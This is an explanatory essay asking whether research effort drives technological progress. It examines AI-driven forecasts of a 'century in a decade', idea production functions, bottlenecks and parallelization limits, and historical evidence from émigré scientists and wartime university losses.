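# Is Thinking Enough? Research Effort, Experiment, Learning by Doing and Institutions as Causes of Technological Progress

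## The question and the concepts it needs

Technological progress is growth in what people can make or do with given resources, through new products, methods and knowledge. Economists have long disagreed about its causes. Research is the most obvious candidate. Others are experiments, the experience firms gain by producing things, lucky accidents, tinkering by craftsmen and users, and the laws and markets that reward people for trying something new. AI forecasters have recently asked how much faster technology would advance if machines could supply almost unlimited research thinking. Some expect a century of progress in ten years, while one prominent economist expects AI to raise economic growth only from about 2% a year to about 2.5%.

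Several of these causes contributed to the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that the body's cells use to build a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system then learns to attack. The ideas behind them took decades to work out. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported how to alter the molecule so that the body would tolerate it, and in January 2020 researchers at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of a Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. Testing then took most of a year. Tens of thousands of volunteers received the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers had to wait until enough of them caught the disease in their ordinary lives. Nobody could have worked out the result beforehand by reasoning alone. Pfizer's engineers also learned from production, cutting the time they needed to make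 a batch by roughly half once they were making the vaccine in bulk.

Incentives and rules sped up the vaccines in some ways and slowed them in others. Governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which made it worth building production lines early. But Dario Amodei observes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that lack of support from other scientists often holds up discoveries of this kind for years, and gives the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a smaller, later delay in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Without the chemistry, the trial, the factories or the orders, few people would have had a vaccine by early 2021, but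 we can't tell from this story alone which of them mattered most.

### Progress and its usual measure

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "technological progress" very broadly, to cover scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances as well as new machines. Nobody has a gauge for that. Economists fall back on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and they get at it by subtraction. If α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, then

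growth of TFP = growth of output − α × growth of capital − (1 − α) × growth of labour.

The economist Robert Solow made the first such calculation in the 1950s. Crawford's *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* reports that US output per worker more than doubled between 1909 and 1949, while capital per worker rose about 30%. If α is a third, the usual round figure, 30% more capital would have raised output per worker by about 9%. Solow had to attribute the rest, nearly a doubling, to something else.

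As Crawford says, that "something else" includes business organisation and the allocation of capital as well as technology. If a government scraps a rule that kept capital in badly run firms, TFP rises even though nobody has learned anything new. TFP also falls in a recession, without any loss of knowledge, because statisticians still count idle machines as capital.

TFP also misses much of what technology contributes. A drug that gives retired people ten more healthy years adds little to measured output. Timothy Taylor, an economics editor who writes the blog Conversable Economist (2026), suggests that such gains from AI could matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on growth. Better technology also makes it worthwhile to buy more machines, and the contribution of those machines is counted as capital's rather than technology's. And when a sector becomes very productive, it may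 shrink as a share of the economy, so further advances in it barely affect the total. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of farming, which produces less than 1% of US output after huge gains in productivity.

This affects the forecasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse's "century in a decade" assumes that TFP normally grows at 1.25% a year, so a century of progress multiplies it about 3.5 times. But in answering the objection that experiments are slow, they say that mathematics, computer science and theoretical economics could provide a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. Such a decade might count as a century of progress in their broad sense but leave TFP close to where it would have been anyway. They concede in a note that one can't infer TFP directly from the average rate of progress across fields.

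### Thinking, research, and better thinkers

Cognitive labour is thinking work, by people or machines, that needs no physical action. Research effort is the amount of work aimed at new knowledge or methods, which economists usually measure by counting researchers or adding up research spending. The two only partly overlap, since an accountant's cognitive labour is not research and a biologist at the bench does much of her research by hand.

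In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett judged that only 6 of the 14 tasks a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists need abstract reasoning alone. Among the 5 most important tasks, only 1 does. Their count excludes planning and directing studies, which takes judgement and coordination but no lab work. The share of cognitive labour in the wider sense must therefore be higher than 6 in 14, though still well short of the whole job.

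The supply of cognitive labour can grow because there are more thinkers or because the thinkers get better, and the difference matters more for machines than for people. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running an AI model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the hardware for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let developers run about 25 times as many equally able copies each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this understates the growth in cognitive labour, since developers could instead run fewer, smarter models. To show how ability can outweigh numbers, they cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move with advice from four strong players.

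The game is weak evidence about research, because voting is a poor way to pool insight and chess players don't have to wait for experiments such as cell cultures. Amodei gives an example from biology. Biologists had known since the 1980s of CRISPR, a bacterial immune mechanism, but took another 25 years to see that they could turn it into a general tool for editing genes. Amodei concludes that cleverer researchers could have done this years sooner. He may be right, but biologists spent part of those years finding out by experiment what the mechanism did. The example still illustrates the difference between having more researchers and having better ones. A thousand additional competent researchers may all try the same obvious thing, while a better researcher notices what existing results already make possible.

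### Complements and substitutes

Suppose a pizzeria has one oven, which bakes 30 pizzas an hour, and one cook, who can prepare 15. A second cook doubles the output. A third adds almost nothing, because the oven is full. Cooks and ovens are complements because each raises the value of the other, and more of one adds little when the other is scarce. The scarce input that limits output, here the oven, is called the bottleneck, or weak link. A gas oven and an electric oven are substitutes, because either can do the other's job.

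The third cook could still add a little by packing the pizzas closer together and watching the timing, perhaps raising output to 32 an hour. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, a fixed supply of one input limits output no matter how much there is of the other. Much of the disagreement about AI and progress is about the size of this elasticity, with machine thinkers as the cooks and laboratories, trials and factories as the oven. Amodei frames the issue in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would add, given everything else that a task needs.

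### Sufficient, largest, pace-setting

People who argue over whether intelligence drives progress are often arguing over different claims.

One is that thinking is sufficient. On this view, enough cognitive labour could make technology advance at any speed, even if no other input increased. Few if any careful authors believe this. Amodei rejects it, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with a model in which progress depends on research thinking alone, but they call it naive and add physical labour and equipment.

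A more modest claim is that thinking is the largest cause of progress. Erdil and Barnett cite official estimates that research funded by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US TFP growth between 1988 and 2022, out of a total of about 0.8. They add about as much again for public research, which brings research to half of TFP growth and a fifth of the growth in output per worker. They conclude that research matters less than people assume. But half of TFP growth could easily be the largest single share, since better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge have to share the other half. The figure for thinking alone must be lower, though, because research budgets also pay for equipment.

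Even in principle, we can't divide a result into shares caused by each input when the inputs are complements, just as we can't say what share of a pizza the oven made. It makes more sense to ask which input would add most to progress if there were 1% more of it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse add physical inputs to their model, they give cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 and all physical inputs 0.3, because about 70% of US research spending goes on labour. Those weights would make thinking the largest cause by far, but this assumes that researchers spend all their paid time thinking, which the list of medical scientists' tasks gives good reason to doubt.

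The most important claim for forecasts is that thinking sets the pace of technological progress, meaning that progress speeds up or slows down as the supply of research thinking grows faster or slower. Economists who hold a version of this claim usually write it as an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from research inputs and the current level of technology. The input that sets the pace need not be the largest cause of progress.

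The most common objection to the optimists is that progress requires experiments. This is true, and it refutes the claim that thinking is sufficient, since no amount of reasoning would have shown in early 2020 that a COVID-19 vaccine worked. But a necessary cause need not be the largest one, so thinking could still be the largest cause of progress. It could also still determine the rate of progress. If drug companies run a trial whenever someone brings them a compound worth testing, the number of trials depends on the number of good ideas, and faster thinking means faster progress even though every drug still needs its trial. A critic therefore has to show that the supply of experiments can't keep up with the ideas and that extra thought can't get much more out of each experiment, both of which MacAskill and Moorhouse deny.

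Their optimism also has a weakness, because an input can limit progress for a long time and then stop being the limit. In the pizzeria, hiring sped up production until the second cook arrived, and after that only another oven would help. Even perfect evidence that past progress followed the number of researchers would come from a world in which researchers were scarce. The relationship might not hold with a billion researchers and the same number of laboratories.

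### Why the question has become urgent, and who is arguing

Cognitive labour is getting cheaper very quickly. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the price of using AI as capable as the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, though the average price customers paid per unit of text stayed roughly constant because they kept moving to better models. Prices have kept falling. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the effective price of OpenAI's models had dropped 38% since the start of August, and that of Anthropic's 22%. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort is growing 25-fold a year or more, against about 4% for human researchers. Their figure counts potential copies of a model, not discoveries, so it measures the growth of one input but not its value. Other inputs are slower. Amodei points out that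 animal experiments can take months and trials in people often take years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that a new power plant or high-tech factory usually takes one to three years.

William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher, think it more likely than not that there will be a century of technological progress within a decade of AI matching human researchers, even allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects other inputs to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but expects AI to get around many of these limits over time. Erdil and Barnett also expect very rapid growth, perhaps ten times today's rate, but mainly from machines doing ordinary work throughout the economy, with only a small part coming from automated research.

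The economists are mostly more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models AI's effect on a field as depending on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them and how tight the bottlenecks are. The goal in his model can be longer life or national security as well as productivity. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. He and Christopher Tonetti build this idea into a model of the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). If past patterns continue, they find that growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Growth explodes if the entire economy comes to behave like the computer industry, but not until around 2060.

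New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) presents a talk in which Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, reaches the same 2.5% by judgement. He thinks the limits are chiefly human. The stronger AI gets, he told The Economist, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025). He lists energy, regulation, data, sluggish institutions and human stupidity among those factors.

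## The argument that research effort drives progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse based their forecast on a theory that growth economists developed in the 1990s to explain why income per person in countries like the United States keeps rising by about 2% a year. In this theory, technology advances because people do research, and the supply of research effort determines how fast it advances. The core of the theory is a single equation, and most of the steps from it to the forecast of a century of progress in ten years are simple arithmetic.

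### Ideas that everyone can use at once

A surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time, but any number of surgeons can use the same technique. Economists call the surgeon's time a rival good and the technique a nonrival one. Paul Romer based a theory of growth on this distinction in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990).

His example is a firm whose engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, which the firm then makes in one factory. If the firm builds an identical second factory, it doubles its output of storage without any new design work. If the engineers had also worked twice as long and designed a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce three times as much storage as the original one. Doubling all the inputs, including design work, therefore more than doubles the output.

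In *Paul Romer*, a review of that work, Charles Jones (2019) explains that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. One more computer makes one worker more productive, but a new idea, such as the first spreadsheet program, can help any number of workers. More researchers add more ideas to the stock, and everybody can draw on them.

In Romer's equation for research, the number of new designs each year is proportional to the number of skilled researchers multiplied by the stock of existing designs. Because researchers can build on everything their predecessors found, a fixed number of them keeps technology growing by the same percentage every year, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate.

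Romer acknowledged that his model left out a great deal. In the paper's introduction he credits trial and error, experimentation and refinement as well as scientific investigation, but his equation includes only skilled people and existing knowledge. He dropped manual labour and equipment from research mainly to keep the algebra manageable, and nobody had shown that laboratories didn't matter. He also wrote that unlimited growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and that theory of this kind couldn't settle whether research opportunities were running out.

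### From the number of researchers to their growth

Romer's equation soon ran into trouble. Rich countries had been adding researchers for decades, so their growth should have kept speeding up, and it hadn't. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, made this objection and changed the model to fit the record. In the modern version, each further percentage improvement in technology takes more work than the last. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this idea production function:

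growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by TFP.
- S is research effort, counted as a number of researchers.
- α (alpha) is a constant for the general productivity of research. It has nothing to do with the α that stood for capital's share of income in the TFP formula.
- λ (lambda) shows how well research effort adds up when many people work at the same time.
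- β (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 because people working on the same problems at the same time often duplicate each other's results. A hundred times as many researchers then make progress only about 32 times as fast. They set β at 2.4. With these two values, each time technology doubles, it takes about nine times as many researchers to maintain the same percentage growth. Both values come from the economist Bloom and colleagues, who assumed λ and estimated β from data for 1930 to 2015.

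Suppose now that technology grows at a steady rate. The right-hand side of the equation must then stay constant, so the boost from extra researchers has to offset exactly the drag from harder problems. S^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of researchers, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives

steady growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of S ÷ β.

In Jones's model, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows rather than on how many there are, which is the main difference from Romer's model. In Romer's model, a large, constant research community produces fast growth for ever. In Jones's, growth gradually fades if the research community stays constant, and technology can keep advancing at a steady percentage rate only if that community grows. A one-off increase in researchers still makes people permanently richer than they would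 have been, but it speeds up growth only for a while. Charles Jones (1998), in *Growth*, uses this distinction to sort models based on ideas: in some, a larger population raises the long-run growth rate, and in others it raises only the level of income.

The theory predicts slow technological progress in a future without AI. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population only while the share of people who go into research rises. If the number of researchers eventually grew by 1% a year, about the present growth rate of the world's population, technology would grow by 0.75 × 1% ÷ 2.4, or about 0.3% a year.

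### A century in a decade

The number of researchers has grown by about 4% a year. That gives steady technology growth of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year, the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse treat as normal. To fit a century of progress into a decade, technology has to grow ten times as fast, at 12.5% a year.

For technology to start growing that fast, S^0.75 must rise tenfold, which takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as many researchers at once. Ideas would then get harder to find ten times as fast, so if the number of researchers went back to growing by 4% a year, technological growth would fall below 4% within the decade. To keep up the new pace, the number of researchers must also grow ten times as fast as usual, by 40% a year, which multiplies it by about 29 over ten years. Together, the two increases multiply the original number of researchers by 21.5 × 29, or about 620.

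Research effort is more likely to rise gradually than to jump. A gradual rise has to reach a higher level to produce the same progress, because less progress happens in the early years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effort would have to double roughly every year, growing a thousandfold over the decade. Solving the equation directly gives about 2,700-fold.

Both numbers are small compared with the growth they expect from AI. In their conservative scenario, which covers the ten years after AI matches human researchers, a shortage of power has stopped developers from making training runs larger, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Even so, the hardware for running models doubles every year, or about a thousandfold over the decade, and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, or about ten-thousandfold over the decade. Together these multiply AI research effort by about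 ten million, or roughly fivefold each year.

They calculate that with that much research effort, TFP would end the decade at around 50 times its starting level, meaning the same workers and machines could produce 50 times as much. At the normal rate, this would take more than 300 years. Solving the equation directly gives a lower figure of about 33 times, which would normally take about 280 years. Research effort would need to grow only about 3,000-fold to fit a century of progress into the decade, which is half as many tenfold increases as the scenario contains. In their aggressive scenario, where AI does speed up its own improvement, research effort grows a hundred-trillion-fold.

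### Four premises and their critics

The arithmetic is sound, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject something that went into it. The case rests on four premises:

1. AI research effort will grow enormously.
2. AI can replace human research thinking.
3. Technological progress will respond to AI's thinking as it has responded to human researchers.
4. Other inputs, such as equipment and slow experiments, will not cancel the gain.

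Few people in this debate dispute that AI research effort will grow greatly, but they disagree about which kinds of AI progress matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in efficiency, which let developers run more AI researchers on the same chips, from gains in capability. In its model, efficiency gains play the role that population growth plays in Jones's. Greater capability raises the limit on what automated research can achieve, but it adds no automated workers. Without efficiency gains, the population of AI researchers would stay fixed, and a fixed population can't keep technology growing exponentially. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, all the growth comes from more hardware and greater efficiency, so smarter models aren't needed. However, the scenario requires efficiency to improve 2.5-fold a year for a decade after training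 runs have stopped growing.

The premise that AI can replace human research thinking is more disputed. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence. If that is right, developers could have systems that excel at improving AI and still need human thinkers in chemistry or medicine.

Another objection is that people might still limit the rate of progress even if AI did nearly all of the research. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy explains this with a simplified version of a 2019 model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones. Suppose technology advances in steps, each step takes twice as many inventor-years as the one before, and the number of human inventors doubles every century. Then each step takes a century. If robots did all the inventing, and each step let the economy build ten times as many robots,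 every step would take a fifth as long as the last, and growth would explode.

Suppose instead that robots take over 2.3% of the remaining human tasks each year, and that no step is complete until every task is finished. After a century people do only a tenth of the tasks they started with, but progress has not accelerated. As robots take over tasks, the people who did them move to the remaining ones. Together with population growth, this increases the labour available for each remaining task by 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Each step therefore takes 23 years, whether robots do 1% of the tasks or 99%.

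This is faster than one step a century, so automation helps a great deal even here. But the pace depends on how quickly robots take over new tasks rather than on how many they already do. The result also holds only if every task is essential. If robots could make up for fewer experiments by analysing the data more thoroughly, it would be as if they did the experiments too, and growth could accelerate. Clancy thinks the human tasks probably are a bottleneck in much of research.

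Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a much stronger result by adding links between industries. Better technology in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning growth that accelerates without limit, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. This fits Clancy's account, in which faster automation also means faster growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes the opposite case, in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks so slowly that those tasks account for more and more of the effective cost of research and eventually determine its pace.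 How fast AI takes over the last human tasks is therefore what matters, and today's share of automated work is a poor guide to that speed.

Most of the economists object mainly to the claim that other inputs won't cancel the gain. Charles Jones and Tonetti's argument about weak links is one such objection, and Cowen's criticism of models that explain growth by a single factor is another. Benjamin Jones's model allows for both this doubt and the one about replacing researchers. Amodei shares the doubt about other inputs, but mainly for the early years.

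MacAskill and Moorhouse have tried to put a price on this objection. With thinking weighted at 0.7, as before, they suppose that physical inputs don't grow at all. To reach a tenfold pace, thinking must then rise about 80-fold at once instead of 21.5-fold, and it must go on growing by 57% a year instead of 40%. Over a decade this comes to roughly 7,400-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario exceeds a thousand times over. (In summing up they give ten billion as the conservative figure, which would make the margin a millionfold, but the components in their own table multiply to ten million.)

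The calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which means that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. Critics deny this. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of laboratories limits the pace of progress, and if that limit is less than ten times today's pace, no amount of thinking will produce a century of progress in a decade. The factor of 10,000 therefore doesn't answer the objection by itself, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that researchers could use experiments far better or replace some of them with simulations.

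Erdil and Barnett attribute only about half of US TFP growth to research, which counts against the remaining premise, that progress will respond to AI's thinking as it has responded to researchers. In the idea production function, only research can raise A. If better management and experience on the factory floor produced part of the past growth, the equation overstates the effect of research, and multiplying researchers would achieve less than it predicts. Romer's omission of laboratories creates a similar problem. As countries hired more researchers, they also bought them instruments and buildings, so the record shows what researchers achieve with equipment and is much weaker evidence of what thinkers could achieve without it.

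### How far the equation can stretch

Even if research explained all past progress, the forecast would apply the equation far beyond the range of the evidence. The world's effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the conservative scenario multiplies research effort by ten million in ten years.

Part of the uncertainty is about λ. Steady growth in the past shows only the ratio of λ to β, because different pairs of values fit it about equally well. With 4% growth in researchers, a λ of 0.75 with a β of 2.4 and a λ of 1 with a β of 3.1 both imply technology growth of about 1.25% to 1.3%. The two pairs give different predictions for a sudden increase in researchers. If the ratio stays the same and λ is 1, achieving a century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold jump in researchers and a total increase of about 290-fold. If λ is 0.5, it requires a hundredfold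 jump and a total increase of about 2,900-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite some evidence that λ is above 0.5. They also cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent duplication arises because the ablest people become researchers first, so average ability falls as the profession grows. Copies of an AI model don't get worse as their number rises, so λ could be closer to 1 for them. The conclusion can hold even if λ is low. With λ at 0.5, the ten-million-fold scenario still produces about 220 years' worth of progress.

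It is less clear that the argument holds under a different kind of equation. Jones's equation was one of two main ways economists reconciled more researchers with steady growth, as *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* explains. The other appears in Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects*, which also starts from the fact that rich countries did more research after the war without growing faster. In Young's model, a bigger market leads firms to develop a greater variety of products. The extra researchers spread out over these products, so each has about as many people improving it as before. If AI researchers spread out in the same way, people would have many more kinds of products to choose from, but each kind might not improve any faster.

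MacAskill and Moorhouse test a formula closer to Young's in a note. Researchers might take on the tasks that are easiest to do side by side first, leaving later arrivals with less and less to do, until almost everyone is waiting for experiments that have to follow one another. To represent this they replace the equation with

growth rate of A = θ × ln(S),

where θ (theta) is a constant and ln is the natural logarithm. In their main equation a tenfold increase in researchers multiplies the growth rate by 5.6, however many researchers there already are. In this one it only adds a fixed amount, about 2.6 percentage points with their numbers. They choose the units so that adding a few researchers today has the same effect in both.

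In this version of the formula, multiplying research effort by ten million raises growth from its normal 1.5% a year to 19.6%, which is still above the 15% needed for a tenfold pace. But the formula leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a tenfold pace is no longer clear when it is included.

They could have conceded more, because the 19.6% growth rate applies only once research effort has reached its full ten-million-fold increase, at the end of the decade. If research effort rises fivefold each year, growth averages about 10.6%, and the decade yields around 70 years' worth of progress. If ideas also get harder to find at the rate in the main equation, that falls to about 35 years' worth. Technology would still advance three or four times as fast as usual, but the decade would not produce a century's worth of progress.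 The history of research can't show which of the two formulas holds for a millionfold increase in effort, since a 20-fold increase took ninety years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse credit this point to Phil Trammell, an economist who now works at Epoch AI. Trammell has since developed a model with a stricter limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A firm can always double its output by building a second copy of its factory, but two research teams doing the same work achieve hardly more than one, since a second copy of a blueprint adds nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks, run them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this parallelization technology. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example, and a simulator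 that lets engineers test many changes to a production line at once would be another.

In this model, effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing their work. The usual equation has no such limit, so it allows technology to double in ten minutes if there are enough researchers. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times.

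Trammell sees two limits of this kind in AI research. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run shorter. And a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another, learn from each other's results and combine their work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same two concerns, even though it forecasts that efficiency gains will expand the automated workforce a hundredfold.

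What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the limit never matters and the conventional forecast stands.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate, but growth won't keep accelerating.

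This weakens a common way of predicting an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing improvement in AI. Forecasters check whether AI algorithms have improved faster than the research effort that went into them. If so, they expect that AI that does its own research should improve at an accelerating rate. In Trammell's model, slower past improvement still rules out an explosion, but faster past improvement no longer guarantees one. Trammell also believes that a shortage of researchers has usually held progress back more than a shortage of ways to divide their work, so it is hard to tell from history how tight the second limit is.

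A century of progress in a decade is a more modest forecast than an explosion, since it needs only a tenfold pace for ten years. Even the least favourable of the three cases might allow that, if growth settled at a high enough rate. The forecast is most at risk in the early years, when research effort would rise much faster than people's ability to organise it. Today's tools might fail to absorb a sudden 21.5-fold increase in researchers. AI researchers have an advantage, because new copies can start with everything the others know and share their results without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain in how many researchers can usefully work together, followed by slower improvement.

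The limit also applies only to the number of researchers. AI systems that do research could get better at choosing what to work on, and developers could make them more varied in how they think. At present they think much too alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but considers the usual evidence for it incomplete, especially on timing.

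Trammell proposes an experiment that could narrow the uncertainty. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. They could then see at what size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

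## Evidence on what more researchers produce

Trammell's proposed experiment would add researchers to a problem and measure what they achieve. Economists have found rougher versions of this experiment in history. The effect of new researchers is usually hard to measure, because they tend to join fields that are already doing well. But twice in the twentieth century, political upheaval abroad sent a group of distinguished scientists to the United States for reasons unrelated to American research.

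### Chemists and mathematicians who changed countries

In April 1933 Germany's new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including professors, and in 1938 it did the same in Austria. Of the 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those later worked in the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, compared American patenting in these émigrés' fields with that in the fields of other German chemists.

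Moser and colleagues sorted patents by the US patent office's technology classes. The émigrés had patented in 60 of these classes. Other German chemists, but no émigrés, had patented in another 106. In the émigrés' classes, US inventors obtained an average of 149 patents a year per class before 1933 and 287 afterwards. In the other classes, the average rose only from 218 to 249. These counts exclude the émigrés' own patents. After adjusting for differences such as the age of each field, they estimate that the émigrés raised US patenting in their fields by at least 31%.

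The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow quickly anyway. To check this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when none of them could have been planning for an American career. The estimate rose to 71%, possibly because antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising American fields, which would have made the simpler comparison understate their effect. The estimates become much less precise, though, after allowing for each field's own trend before 1933.

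American inventors who already worked in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive. The growth came from inventors new to those fields, about three quarters of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The 47 inventors who shared a patent with an émigré together had 8 patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards.

Even so, 26 people can hardly have caused the whole increase. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year, or somewhat fewer if patents that belong to several classes are counted only once. The émigrés obtained only 157 US patents in five decades. Moser and colleagues suspect that the professors were part of a larger movement, which included at least 34 younger German chemists. The newcomers might also have invented something else without the émigrés, so the gain to the whole economy may be smaller than the gain to chemistry.

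Mathematics should be an even better case for the view that thinking drives progress, since mathematicians need hardly any equipment. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Between 1992 and 2008, the average émigré in the United States published 27 papers, compared with about 7 for the average American mathematician who had been active before they came. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. He then found that a Soviet visitor knew a whole body of work on such problems.

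Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades and specialised differently from Americans. They published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper in that field, but only 0.06 in statistics. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans whose earlier work resembled Soviet work with those whose work didn't. They used each group's record before 1992 to predict how many papers it would publish a year, on average, between 1992 and 1999.

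| Group | Predicted papers a year | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans most exposed to Soviet competition | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans least exposed | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés in the US | none | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The exposed Americans published about 1,000 fewer papers a year than expected from their record. Even with the émigrés' own papers, the total did not rise. In a second estimate, which runs to 2008, the total was about 280 papers a year higher than it would have been without the influx. Neither difference in the total is statistically significant.

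Borjas and Doran attribute this to the number of jobs, which hardly changed. Mathematics departments that award doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with PhDs in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. When a department hired a Soviet mathematician, another mathematician usually went without a post. Many younger Americans in the exposed fields moved to lower-ranked universities with heavier teaching loads, or left research altogether. The émigrés' students published more than other students, but only about 3% of students had an émigré adviser.

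Counting papers is a crude way to measure progress in mathematics. The émigrés' papers may have been better than the ones they displaced, and total citations rose slightly, though again not significantly. Still, the study shows that having more thinkers doesn't always add much to output, even in a subject that needs no laboratories. The scarce input in this case was paid research posts, which AI systems don't need. But Borjas and Doran also mention readers' limited attention, which could become scarcer if machines wrote most of the papers.

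The chemists may have had more effect because their fields had room to grow. Moser and colleagues suggest that mathematicians competed for journal space and other resources that were fixed in the short run. In both studies, established researchers gained little from the newcomers.

### Losing scientists and losing buildings

The Nazi dismissals also make it possible to study the universities that the scientists left. About 15% of all scientists at German and Austrian universities lost their posts. A few years later, Allied bombing destroyed buildings at some universities and left others untouched. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used the two shocks to compare the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings.

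Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output typically varies) in the short run, while losing 10% of its buildings reduced it by about 0.05. Departments that had dismissed scientists were still behind almost 50 years later, but those whose buildings were bombed had recovered by 1961. Losing star scientists did the most damage. In related work that Moser and colleagues cite, Waldinger found that the colleagues who remained were no less productive than before. The damage lasted because the departments went on to hire weaker people.

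This is good evidence that able scientists were scarcer than buildings in the mid-twentieth century, but not that scientists can do without buildings. The bombed departments recovered because money and a few years' work could replace what they had lost, whereas no amount of money could quickly produce another Einstein. AI might make laboratories scarcer than researchers, because once a company has trained an AI researcher, it can copy it far more quickly than anyone can build a laboratory.

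Waldinger also warns that science now relies much more on expensive equipment. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) examines modern laboratories, using about a hundred fires and other disasters at research institutions in Europe and North America. It compares 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16% less on average after the disaster and showed no sign of recovery 20 years later.

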